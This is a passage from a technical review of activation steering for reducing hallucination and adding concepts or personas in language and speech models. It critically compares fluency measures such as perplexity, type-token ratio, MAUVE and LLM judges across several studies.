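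Steered texts from instruction-tuned models were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones, and their fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2. High fluency after steering can therefore mean that the steering had almost no effect. Steering to remove toxicity affected these models more.

Instruction-tuned models do not always show this resistance. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, also used in the earlier study, and chose the steering strength separately for each concept. On a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, the model scored 0.15 without steering, 0.41 with CAA and 0.58 with Linear AcT. The concepts and prompts also differed from those in the earlier study, so the choice of strength may not fully explain the different results.

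Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept, and they kept the text fluent. Both were worse than all three steering methods at removing toxicity. A method's success at adding a concept is therefore a poor guide to how well it removes unwanted content, and removal is closer to the task of reducing hallucination. The toxicity results may still not carry over to hallucination, because toxicity is mostly a matter of wording and a false statement can be worded exactly like a true one.

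### Why perplexity failed

Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency, whereas it would be close to −1 if lower perplexity meant better writing. The two were uncorrelated because predictable texts, which have low perplexity, included both simple, fluent writing and repetitive writing. High perplexity could come from garbled text, but also from good writing with unusual words.

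Their best example of unusual writing comes from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that had to describe a sound and mention socks. It wrote, "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Few readers would call this disfluent, but a language model would assign a low probability to "whisper of a sock".

They also published the perplexities of five short texts. Counting the words in each one gives the type-token ratios in the last column.

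| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 | −0.001 | 1.00 |
| A rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 0.224 | 0.90 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.542 | 0.58 |
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.600 | 0.17 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 | 0.86 |

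Perplexity ranks the loop best of the five texts and the grammatical question by far the worst, while the type-token ratio ranks the loop last. The question has a high perplexity partly because of its odd subject and partly because it is short. A scoring model has little context for the first few words of any text, and in a short text these words make up a large share of the average.

In the third column, which measures the text's similarity to the concept's name, the loop scores higher than the two sensible sentences about carrots. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept scores across the experiment, so it is a good guide to whether steering has taken effect. But a researcher who used it to choose a steering strength could end up with a model that repeats "carrot" endlessly. Using CHAIR to evaluate captions carries a similar risk.

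Perplexity can still be informative when its correlation with fluency is zero. Suppose that four sets of texts, consisting of loops, plain prose, ornate prose and garbled text, have perplexities of 3, 10, 30 and 80, respectively. If their fluency scores are 0, 2, 2 and 0, the rank correlation is exactly zero, even though the texts at both extremes are bad. A very low or very high perplexity would therefore be a reason to read the texts, but a decrease in perplexity is not always an improvement.

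Researchers also check steered models with knowledge tests such as MMLU, but these use multiple-choice questions and so reveal little about how well the models write. In November 2026, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues reported in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that, for some behaviours, a measure based on hidden states predicted whether steering would work on individual multiple-choice questions but was unreliable when the models wrote open-ended answers.

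### What 48 averages can show

The correlations compare 48 averages, one for each of the eight models with each of the five methods or with none. These averages are not independent, because the same models and methods recur. If they were independent, the true correlation would probably lie between about 0.7 and 0.9 for the type-token ratio and between about −0.3 and 0.3 for perplexity, but the real uncertainty is larger.

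Averages also hide differences between individual texts. The result supports using the type-token ratio to compare methods that differ greatly in how much they repeat, but it does not show that the ratio can identify the more fluent of two captions.

Pooling the base and instruction-tuned models may have affected both correlations. Macocco and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned models tended to write shorter texts with a more varied vocabulary and a higher perplexity. They also had the highest fluency. This difference between the groups would raise the correlation between perplexity and fluency, even if lower perplexity went with better fluency within each group. It would also strengthen the correlation for the type-token ratio. Separate correlations for the two groups would show how much of each result comes from this difference.

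The type-token ratio is biased against long texts, particularly when they loop. The sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.60. Two copies have a ratio of 0.30, and eight copies have 0.075. The 100-token limit kept the lengths in this experiment fairly similar, and the researchers found only negligible relative changes when they allowed 300 tokens. Captions can vary much more in length, so the ratio should cover the same number of opening words in each one.

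The ratio also cannot detect garbled text. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would score close to 1 because almost all of them would be different. The ratio did well in this experiment because the main failure was gross repetition, usually of the concept itself. Macocco and colleagues doubt it would be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage. The fluency correlations come only from the task of adding concepts, which encourages this kind of repetition more directly than removing false objects would.

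### How a language model judges fluency

The result depends on whether the judge's fluency ratings are sound. The judge's instructions came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a steering benchmark with 500 concepts. In the fluency prompt, the judge is told to ignore whether the text is complete, relevant or informative, and to look for unnatural phrasing, awkward transitions, grammatical errors and repetitive structures. A score of 0 means the text is highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive, 1 means it has noticeable errors, and 2 means it is almost perfect.

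The judge's prompt names repetition as a fault, so some agreement between its scores and the type-token ratio is built in. The agreement still has some value because readers also object to repetitive text, but scores from a judge without this instruction might correlate less strongly with the ratio.

AxBench combines the scores for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f) by their harmonic mean:

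$$\text{overall}=\frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1i+\frac1f}$$

The overall score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. A text that is only somewhat fluent but gets full marks on the other two scores gets 1.5 overall. A repetitive loop with a fluency of 0 gets 0 overall, however often it names the concept, whereas an ordinary average could give it up to 1.33.

On two instruction-tuned Gemma models, prompting had an average overall score of 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best steering method and 0.239 for adding the difference between average hidden states. Raising the steering strength consistently made answers less relevant to the instruction. Steering with sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into many separate features, scored only 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result understates what the features can do. With a supervised method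 for choosing and labelling features, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning baseline.

Wu and colleagues have the judge explain each rating before giving it. Macocco and colleagues reversed the order, which brought the ratings closer to human ratings and cut the output for each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. They then rated 1,200 texts themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced them. The judge's fluency score matched the human score in 1,004 of the 1,188 cases they report, and differed by one point in 169 and by two points in 15.

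They summarize the agreement by a linear kappa, which compares the average gap between two ratings with the gap expected by chance:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{observed average gap}}{\text{average gap expected by chance}}$$

The observed gap for fluency was 0.17 points and kappa was 0.62. This implies that pairing the same ratings at random would have given a gap of about 0.44.

| Rating | Kappa between judge and human | Same score |
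|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.620 | 85% |
| Concept added | 0.779 | 84% |
| Instruction followed | 0.456 | 69% |
| Toxicity removed | 0.856 | 86% |

Agreement on instructions was low because the judge often gave full marks to answers that didn't do what the human raters wanted. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" might define the word "belief", when the raters wanted it to explain an actual belief.

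A kappa of 0.62 is high enough to support the main result, particularly because averaging over thousands of texts removes much of the random error. But the human raters were the researchers themselves, and they used the judge's instructions. On 30 texts that all of them rated, their kappa with each other averaged 0.82 across the different ratings, which was higher than their agreement with the judge.

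### The October 2026 human study

Xenos and colleagues used 23 human raters to test a model judge while evaluating CCS (Contrastive Covariance Steering), their method for removing unrelated differences, such as topic or style, from a steering direction. The study used ten concepts from AxBench and 296 responses to 60 instructions. Some responses were unsteered, and the rest came from four steering methods.

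Each rater scored 17 or 18 responses without knowing which method had produced them. The first screen showed only the response and asked about fluency. The second added the instruction and the third showed the concept, so neither could influence the fluency score. Raters had to ignore formatting and cut-off endings but mark down responses that kept repeating phrases. To qualify, they had to give a 0 to a practice text that contained the same sentence three times.

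Of the responses, 94 had more than one rater. The raters' fluency scores matched exactly in 71.1% of comparisons. Gwet's AC2, an agreement statistic designed for ratings that cluster at one end of a scale, was 0.780.

The AC2 figure makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Human raters gave the top fluency score to 77% of all responses. Two people who gave the top score that often, but at random, would match on 62% to 65% of responses, depending on how they divided their other scores. If the 94 responses had a similar spread of scores, an ordinary kappa for exact matches would be about 0.2. The study therefore contains little evidence that the raters agreed on which responses were less fluent, although they could agree that most were fine.

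Agreement between people and the model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, was also weak. The rank correlation for single responses was 0.194 on fluency, compared with 0.548 for both concept and relevance. The judge gave 59% of the responses a fluency score of 1, and human scores averaged 0.33 points higher.

Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the judge's stricter standard and to the many human scores at the maximum. Strictness alone cannot lower a rank correlation, because a uniformly stricter judge would still put the texts in the same order. The many tied scores at the maximum can lower it, and so can chance differences between raters, since 202 of the 296 responses had only one rater. These two factors could account for much of the weak correlation, but neither is evidence that the judge's finer distinctions were right.

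The two studies are compatible if a model judge can tell repetitive loops from normal prose but is unreliable at grading prose that is mostly readable. The texts in the June study included many severe failures from base models. The October study used each method at its best strength on an instruction-tuned model, so severe failures were probably less common. Methods for reducing hallucination often produce mild damage, such as a reused sentence template, and the judge has not been shown to measure differences of this kind well.

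The human ratings and the judge's ratings put the five methods in the same order on the combined score, but a method can lead on that score because it adds the concept well. On fluency alone, CCS scored lower than the unsteered model on a third of the instructions.

Tests of single answers can miss failures that develop over a conversation. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B held 20-turn conversations under greedy decoding, and the model judge scored each reply. With CAA, the share of replies that were at least somewhat fluent fell from 65% in the first three turns to 13% in the last three, because the model got stuck in loops. With CCS it fell from 98% to 83%, and with an ordinary instruction it stayed at 100%. Self-reinforcement is a likely reason for the decline, since repetition in one reply becomes part of the context for the next.

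### Comparing whole collections with MAUVE

Researchers doubted perplexity before the June study. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing a large collection of generated texts with a collection written by people. Their measure is meant to detect both text that people would not write, such as loops, and kinds of human text that the model never produces.

A language model first turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. An algorithm sorts these lists into several hundred clusters, and the program counts how many human and generated texts fall into each one. This gives two distributions, P for people and Q for the model. It then mixes them in different proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and plots the points

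$$\left(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)},\;e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R)}\right)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and c is usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate.

Suppose there are only two clusters, with human texts split evenly between them and all of a looping model's texts in the first. An equal mixture R of the two distributions has three-quarters of its weight in the first cluster, and the point on the curve is about (0.24, 0.49). If the distributions were identical, the point would be (1, 1).

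Pillutla and colleagues compared this with a more careful use of perplexity, in which the score is the gap between the perplexities of generated and human text. A smaller gap should mean better text. These are the results for the largest GPT-2:

| Decoding method | Perplexity gap (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 11.3 | 0.02 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 19.3 | 0.88 |
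| Nucleus sampling | 1.54 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately bad text | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The gap correctly favours nucleus sampling, but it ranks the repetitive greedy text above ordinary sampling. The text in the last row was generated to exploit the measure. The program chose the first 15% of the tokens at random and then picked tokens that brought the perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The result was nonsense with an almost perfect score. A perplexity close to that of good text therefore does not guarantee quality either, though an ordinary decoding method is unlikely to produce such text by accident.

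MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human judgments of how human-like the texts seemed, compared with 0.81 for the perplexity gap and −0.17 for a measure of repetition. This is almost the reverse of what Macocco and colleagues found, probably because the texts had different faults. All eight settings in the MAUVE comparison used ordinary or nucleus sampling, which rarely produces loops, so a repetition measure had little to detect. In the steering experiments, loops were the main fault. A fluency measure that works for one intervention may fail for another that damages the text in a different way.

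MAUVE is hard to apply to steered models because it needs suitable human text for comparison. Macocco and colleagues decided against it because they would have needed human examples for every concept and style. The human captions in MSCOCO are mostly single sentences, so comparing them with LLaVA's paragraphs would largely measure length and style. Researchers could use the unmodified model's captions as the reference, but MAUVE would then measure closeness to those captions instead of quality. MAUVE also gives one score for a whole collection of texts, so it cannot identify which ones loop.

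### How an average can hide an error

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, examine the other use of perplexity, measuring how well a model predicts a correct text. They prove that if a model of a common type can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence, it must copy some similar sequences wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

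One of their examples uses a long row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. The two inputs are so similar that the model eventually treats them alike and writes a final 0 for both. If it gives the correct final 1 a probability of 0.001 and every other digit a probability of nearly 1, the perplexity is 2.0 for a row of ten digits but only 1.007 for a row of a thousand. The error is the same, but it has less effect on the perplexity of the longer row because perplexity averages over all the digits.

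Perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Another answers 85% correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 85%. The second model has the lower perplexity, 1.53 compared with 1.60, because the first model's confident mistakes greatly increase its perplexity.

The proof does not cover fluency, and the experiments used copying and a simple calculation on strings of digits. But perplexity averages over the tokens of any long text, so a single invented object in a caption of a hundred tokens would hardly change it. Perplexity therefore cannot be used as evidence of accuracy either.

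### SAFE and its perplexity scores

Hallucination researchers still use perplexity to test fluency. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced SAFE, which compares a token's log-probability with and without the image. If the image barely raises the probability, SAFE lowers the token's score, most strongly at the beginning of the text.

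To test whether steering LLaVA-1.5 away from hallucination harms its writing, researchers calculated the perplexity of its answers with two other language models, Qwen2-7B and GPT-2-medium.

| Benchmark | Method | Perplexity, Qwen2-7B | Perplexity, GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | Beam search | 12.78 | 34.18 |
| HallusionBench | OPERA | 16.93 | 31.70 |
| HallusionBench | SAFE | 12.95 | 34.08 |
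| MMHal-Bench | Beam search | 10.50 | 25.37 |
| MMHal-Bench | OPERA | 45.23 | 59.18 |
| MMHal-Bench | SAFE | 10.23 | 24.71 |

Zhao and colleagues call the lower perplexity on MMHal-Bench tentative evidence that SAFE makes the text more coherent. They add that perplexity is "a rough proxy" for this kind of output and that stronger claims need human evaluation. In their conclusion, they nevertheless write that early intervention works "without substantially degrading fluency".

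The caveat is justified because a drop in perplexity from 10.50 to 10.23 could come from better sentences, simpler words or slightly more repetition. The ranking of methods also depends on the scoring model. On HallusionBench, OPERA has the worst perplexity of the three methods under Qwen2-7B and the best under GPT-2-medium. Still, the figures make it unlikely that SAFE often produces garbled text. Long loops are also unlikely on these two benchmarks, because the answers averaged only 33 to 37 tokens.

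Captions are a harder test because they are longer. On LLaVA-1.5, SAFE lowered CHAIR-s from 56.2% with beam search to 53.0%, but average length also fell from 102.6 to 95.3 and object recall from 76.4% to 74.6%. By the length formula used for VTI, the shorter captions alone would lower CHAIR-s to about 53.6%, almost the whole improvement. Zhao and colleagues divide CHAIR-s by caption length and still find a small advantage for SAFE, 0.60 compared with 0.62. Dividing by the lengths in their main results gives 0.56 for SAFE and 0.55 for beam search, so the advantage depends on how they count length. They report perplexity only for the two sets of short answers, not for the captions.

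## Truthfulness and persona steering at rising strength

Raising the steering strength in steps shows where the benefit levels off and where the text starts to degrade, which a test at a single strength can miss. Researchers have done this with text models steered towards truthful answers, personas and emotions. In several cases, the text became incoherent while the trait was still strong, and tests of knowledge and fluency showed little sign of the problem beforehand.

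### How Inference-Time Intervention works

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI; Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to steer a model away from false statements, and Macocco and colleagues later included it in their comparison. Li, Patel and colleagues started from evidence that models can hold correct information and still answer wrongly. On TruthfulQA, a simple classifier that read LLaMA-7B's internal states was about 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers.

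To find where this information lies, they fed the model 5,918 question-answer pairs and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained a separate linear classifier for each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many classifiers did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. ITI steers only the heads with the most accurate classifiers, usually 48 of the model's 1,024.

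For each selected head, the direction θ points from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. If σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, ITI changes the output x at every token to

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

The steering strength α was usually 15, so ITI moved each selected head by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range. Such a large shift can still change the model very little. When Li and colleagues used random directions with α at 20, the next-token predictions had a Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) of only 0.02 from the original ones, compared with 0.27 for the truth directions at the same α. This suggests that the direction of a shift matters more than its size, but equal values of α do not guarantee equally long shifts, and the comparison did not measure repetition.

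### More true answers, fewer informative ones

As the steering strength α rose, LLaMA-7B gave more true answers but also replied "I have no comment" more often, which TruthfulQA counts as true. The product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores therefore rose at first and then fell. The informativeness figures below are this product divided by truthfulness. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions.

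| Model | True, without → with ITI | Informative, without → with ITI | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 1.41 |

Refusals can explain only part of the improvement. Even if every uninformative answer counted as true, the share of Vicuna's answers that were both true and informative would have risen from about 48% to 72%.

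ITI also changed how the models predicted ordinary web text. Vicuna's perplexity on this text, calculated from the published cross-entropy, rose from about 14 to 29. This indicates a large change in the model, but not necessarily in the quality of its answers.

One variant of ITI steered selected activation values from across the heads instead of whole heads. It answered 55.3% of the questions truthfully, compared with 45.1% for the standard version in the same test. But only about 71% of its answers were informative, and its KL divergence was 1.95, compared with 0.27 for the standard version.

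Li and colleagues argue that shifting one attention head can hardly disrupt fluency, and they saw no drastic change in style. They did not count repetition, and most answers are a single sentence, which leaves little room for repeated text. Broken text can also be scored as truthful. When asked about people born in the Year of the Snake, LLaMA with ITI wrote that they "are said to have a personality that is" and stopped. The published results list this as a true answer. The unmodified model also left a sentence unfinished elsewhere, so ITI may not be the cause.

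### Letting uncertainty set the strength

ITI steers every token equally, although a model is more certain of some tokens than others. *Preemptive Hallucination Control in LLMs Using Representation Engineering with Uncertainty Aware Steering* (Obule, 2026) tests whether steering should be stronger where the model is less certain. The fixed version adds a truthfulness direction, at a strength of 0.15, to the hidden states of several layers. The adaptive version adjusts the strength in the last two of these layers according to a measure of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

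Fixed steering raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions from 31.3% to 43.0%, while the best adaptive version reached 41.0%. Only Mistral-7B did better with adaptive steering, at 55.2% compared with 54.6% for fixed steering. Obule then had three models write answers to 100 questions and a language model judge the answers.

| Steering (true / informative) | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
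|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90% / 90% | 94% / 100% | 95% / 3% |
| Adaptive, by entropy | 83% / 98% | 92% / 88% | 96% / 9% |
| Adaptive, by attention | 83% / 98% | 92% / 81% | 93% / 8% |

The thesis gives all three unmodified models the same scores, 94% for truthfulness and 88% for informativeness. Identical scores are very unlikely, and these conflict with Obule's description of Qwen's unmodified answers as often incoherent, so the comparison with the unmodified models is unreliable. The scores for the steered models are more useful, but they give no sign that adaptive steering makes free-form answers more truthful. Manual inspection showed that it made them longer, less focused and more speculative, so LLaMA's higher informativeness score does not mean that its answers were better.

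Qwen's scores suggest that incoherent answers, like refusals, can count as true while telling the reader almost nothing.

Adaptive steering probably failed because uncertainty barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A token from a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a token from a right answer only 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. At a base strength of 0.4, the entropy version beat fixed steering on multiple-choice questions with LLaMA, but only by about seven questions (46.4% to 45.5%).

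### Persona directions that break the text

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied the damage from steering in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist persona called "loser". The hallucination trait is a tendency to invent facts in order to seem knowledgeable.

For each trait, the models answered 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts, general instructions that come before the user's question. One prompt in each pair encouraged the trait and the other discouraged it. The steering direction v is the average difference between the hidden states in the two conditions, as in the CAA method that Macocco and colleagues tested.

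A positive steering strength α adds the trait and a negative one suppresses it. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the strength of the trait and for coherence. These are the scores of published examples from Qwen, which also had a system prompt asking for the trait:

| Strength α | Humour: trait / coherence | Loser: trait / coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 / 78.3 | 53.8 / 89.5 |
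| 1.0 | 91.2 / 45.6 | 89.1 / 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 / 10.7 | 90.1 / 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 / 2.2 | 94.9 / 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 / 0.3 | 95.8 / 37.1 |

In the humour example, the first step added about three points to the trait and lowered coherence by 33. At a strength of 2.0, an answer about recycling ended by repeating "like" and "I'm like". The loser example lost coherence more slowly, but most of its trait gain came at the first step. Raising the strength from 1.0 to 2.5 added seven points to the trait and lowered coherence by 34. The passionate example stayed the most coherent at first, scoring 91.9 at a strength of 1.0, but it also fell to 18.8 at the highest strength.

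In both models and for all six traits, coherence fell more steeply and at lower steering strengths when Izawa and colleagues amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. They attribute this to amplification producing states unlike those behind the model's usual text. Suppression moves the model towards ordinary answers, so stronger steering is needed before the text breaks down.

This result is mildly encouraging for methods that suppress hallucination. But the sign of the steering coefficient α depends only on how the researcher defines the direction, because adding truthfulness and subtracting falsehood can be the same operation. The risk to text quality may instead depend on how unusual the resulting states are for the model. Excessive suppression also lowered coherence.

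The coherence scores for the hallucination trait should be interpreted with extra caution. The judge's instructions reserve a score of 100 for answers without hallucinations, but also allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100. Some of the apparent loss of coherence could therefore come from the invented content that the steering was meant to produce.

### What the standard tests missed

Izawa and colleagues also ran three common tests of steered models. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the written answers were badly degraded.

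In Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts whether steering added or suppressed a trait, but coherence fell much faster when steering added it. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely, which can happen when the damaged text is more often garbled than repetitive.

The third test, IFEval, checks whether answers obey specific instructions. Its scores fell modestly, although coherence had already collapsed at lower strengths. A rambling answer can still satisfy many of the instructions, because they concern features that a program can check, such as length or format.

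### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering at a layer's hidden state, the usual place, was part of the problem. The hidden state combines the output of all earlier layers, so a direction measured there may include differences unrelated to the trait. Adding the direction would amplify those differences too.

They therefore traced how each trait's direction changed from layer to layer. It turned sharply at one attention layer, usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. They then scored each head i in that layer by the dot product of its own contribution to the trait, c_i, with the layer's total, c:

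$$s_i=\langle c_i,\,c\rangle$$

A high score means the head contributes strongly in the same direction as the whole layer. Three heads stood out in each model. When the researchers set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, the traits became much weaker, while coherence and MMLU accuracy remained stable.

To compare places to steer, they calculated the average control over a trait that was possible while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The table gives the more conservative of their two summaries for the hallucination trait. Higher numbers mean better control.

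| Where the steering acts | Adding, Qwen | Adding, Llama | Suppressing, Qwen | Suppressing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the layer (the usual place) | 26.0 | 27.3 | 33.6 | 13.7 |
| Hidden state after attention | 42.8 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| Output of the attention layer | 45.3 | 24.9 | 37.1 | 47.2 |
| Three heads | 59.8 | 25.6 | 62.6 | 89.2 |

Steering the three heads gave the best control when suppressing any of the six traits in either model. It was less consistent when adding traits, and for hallucination in Llama it did slightly worse than steering in the usual place. The researchers had to use a different set of heads in layer 19 to control hallucination in Qwen.

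The suppression results are strong evidence that steering fewer components can protect coherence. They are weaker evidence about ordinary hallucination, because the system prompt told the model to make things up and the steering only had to cancel that instruction. Steering three heads that control style may not help when a model gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one.

When three people compared pairs of texts for coherence, they agreed with the model judge 91.7% of the time. But each pair matched a text the judge had scored above 80 with one it had scored between 10 and 30, so the test shows only that the judge can detect severe damage.

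The damage may also vary with the model. In Gemma-3-12B, the heads that control traits were spread over several layers, and coherence did not fall even at the strength that maximized the trait.

### Human ratings at eight strengths

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama-3-8B towards six emotions by adding a direction to every layer. Each of 190 people read texts written at eight steering strengths for each emotion, and rated the texts' emotional intensity and comprehensibility from 0 to 7.

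| Strength (emotion / comprehensibility) | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 / 5.91 | 0.75 / 5.83 | 0.85 / 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 / 5.66 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 2.17 / 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 / 5.58 | 3.21 / 4.97 | 2.53 / 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 / 5.16 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.03 / 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 3.36 / 5.00 | 4.60 / 3.47 | 4.50 / 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 / 4.10 | 4.86 / 2.77 | 4.80 / 4.11 |

The texts at strength 0 were identical for every emotion, yet their average comprehensibility ranged from 5.79 to 5.91 in the first row, so differences of about 0.1 could be noise. The declines up to strength 0.15 are not much larger. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of around 0.15 for this reason, but at that strength each of these three emotions had reached only about 30% of its largest increase. Beyond strength 0.25, disgust rose by only 0.32 points while comprehensibility fell by 1.89.

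At the highest strength, steering towards surprise sharply reduced the quality of the text, yet readers saw slightly less surprise than without steering (1.18 instead of 1.47). Steering can therefore damage the writing even when it doesn't produce the intended emotion. Steering towards joy or sadness did much less harm, so a strength that is safe for one direction may be unsafe for another.

The same model that wrote the texts also rated their comprehensibility. Its ratings began to fall at about the same steering strengths as the human ratings and put the emotions in a similar order. But the human ratings varied much more, especially at high strengths. Some of the difference may be because the model was asked about clarity and logic, while the people were given no definition of comprehensibility.

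The study's abstract reports an average correlation of 0.776 between human and model ratings of quality, but the detailed results show that this figure compares ratings of emotional intensity. It therefore does not support using the model to judge text quality. Even the emotion ratings differed clearly. The automatic classifier gave nearly the maximum score to the strongest disgust and fear texts, while human averages stayed below 5 out of 7. In the angry texts, people noticed anger mixed with disgust and sadness, but the classifier mostly detected disgust.

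### Steering fewer tokens and limiting the shift

Strength can also mean how often a method steers. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tests a version that steers each token with probability p. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find directions for toxicity, fear and sadness, and tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

They combined all steering with three safeguards: norm restoration, clamping and a repetition penalty. Norm restoration, in its usual form, returns a steered state to its original length:

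$$h'=\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h+\alpha v}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}$$

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and steering adds (6, 0). The result, (9, 4), has length 9.8, so norm restoration shrinks it to about (4.6, 2.0). The length is back to 5, but the second number has halved even though steering added nothing to it. Very strong steering could therefore erase most of what the state contained, even with norm restoration. Clamping instead limits how far the state goes along the steering direction. With a limit of 6, the state would become (6, 4), leaving the second number intact.

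With Llama, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Emotions needed more frequent steering, with 70% of the tokens giving over 75% of the full effect. In Gemma's toxicity test, perplexity and the share of repeated three- and four-token sequences both rose with the share of steered tokens, even though the repetition penalty probably hid some of the damage. Every steered run used all three safeguards, so these comparisons can't isolate how much each one helped.

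It is also unclear whether steering random tokens is better than steering every token less. At a fixed α, the average push per token is pα, so steering half of the tokens halves the total. The main comparison does not include steering every token at half strength, which might preserve as much of the effect. The best α rose as p fell, as expected if the total amount of steering mattered most. Comparing random steering with steering every token at the same average push would show whether the gaps between steered tokens help prevent repetition.

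### Whisper, where a correct transcript exists

There are many acceptable ways to answer a question or caption an image, so it is hard to measure how much good text an intervention spoils. Speech recognition is easier to check because recorded speech has a correct transcript. Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, sometimes writes fluent sentences when a recording contains only noise. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) steered Whisper to prevent this and also tested it on real speech.

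Two methods steer Whisper's audio encoder and leave its text decoder alone. The first adds the average difference between the encoder's states for clips that do not cause hallucination and its states for clips that do. The second, more successful method uses a sparse autoencoder. A classifier identifies the features most closely linked to hallucination, and the method weakens those that promote it and strengthens those that counteract it. In this method's additive form, each change is proportional to the feature's average activation, so that normally weak features are not changed too much.

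On 26,963 clips without speech, this lowered the share of false transcriptions from 72.63% to 14.11% for the small version of Whisper, and from 86.88% to 27.33% for the large one. To find out whether the method harmed correct transcription, the researchers measured the word error rate on English speech:

$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{\text{wrong words}+\text{missing words}+\text{extra words}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

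Word error rate, unlike CHAIR, penalizes both loops and early endings. If the correct transcript had six words, Whisper would have an error rate of 100% if it repeated the whole sentence and 67% if it stopped after two words. Aparin and colleagues report only a small increase in word error rate, which is better evidence of preserved quality than a stable perplexity would be.

The count of false transcriptions is less direct. Whisper discards its output when it estimates that speech is unlikely and has low confidence in the words. Any clip without speech that gets past this filter counts as a hallucination. Steering could therefore lower the count by changing these estimates, even if the underlying text stayed the same. Users would still benefit, because they would no longer see the false text. But the filter can also discard real speech, so Aparin and colleagues define a second error rate,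 the share of speech recordings that Whisper wrongly discards. They also monitored transcription quality while tuning the steering, apparently on the same speech collections that they used for testing, so quality could suffer somewhat more on new recordings.

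## Selective correction and outside selection in BRACS, OPERA and HaloProbe

Steering less often, or only as strongly as each step requires, might reduce hallucination with less damage to the text. BRACS, for example, corrects the hidden state only when the model's attention to the image is weak. OPERA and HaloProbe don't change the hidden states, but influence which of several candidate texts the model continues. HaloProbe can also mark suspected false objects in a finished caption for another model to remove. All three methods lower CHAIR scores, but none of the papers introducing them reports a repetition score for its own method's captions.

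### The smallest correction that reaches a threshold

Jana and colleagues presented BRACS (Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering) in May 2026. In each steered layer, it monitors h, the average raw attention score between the current token's query and the keys of all the image tokens. If h is below a threshold τ, which is −5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, BRACS adds the shortest vector θ that raises h to the threshold. Otherwise, it does nothing.

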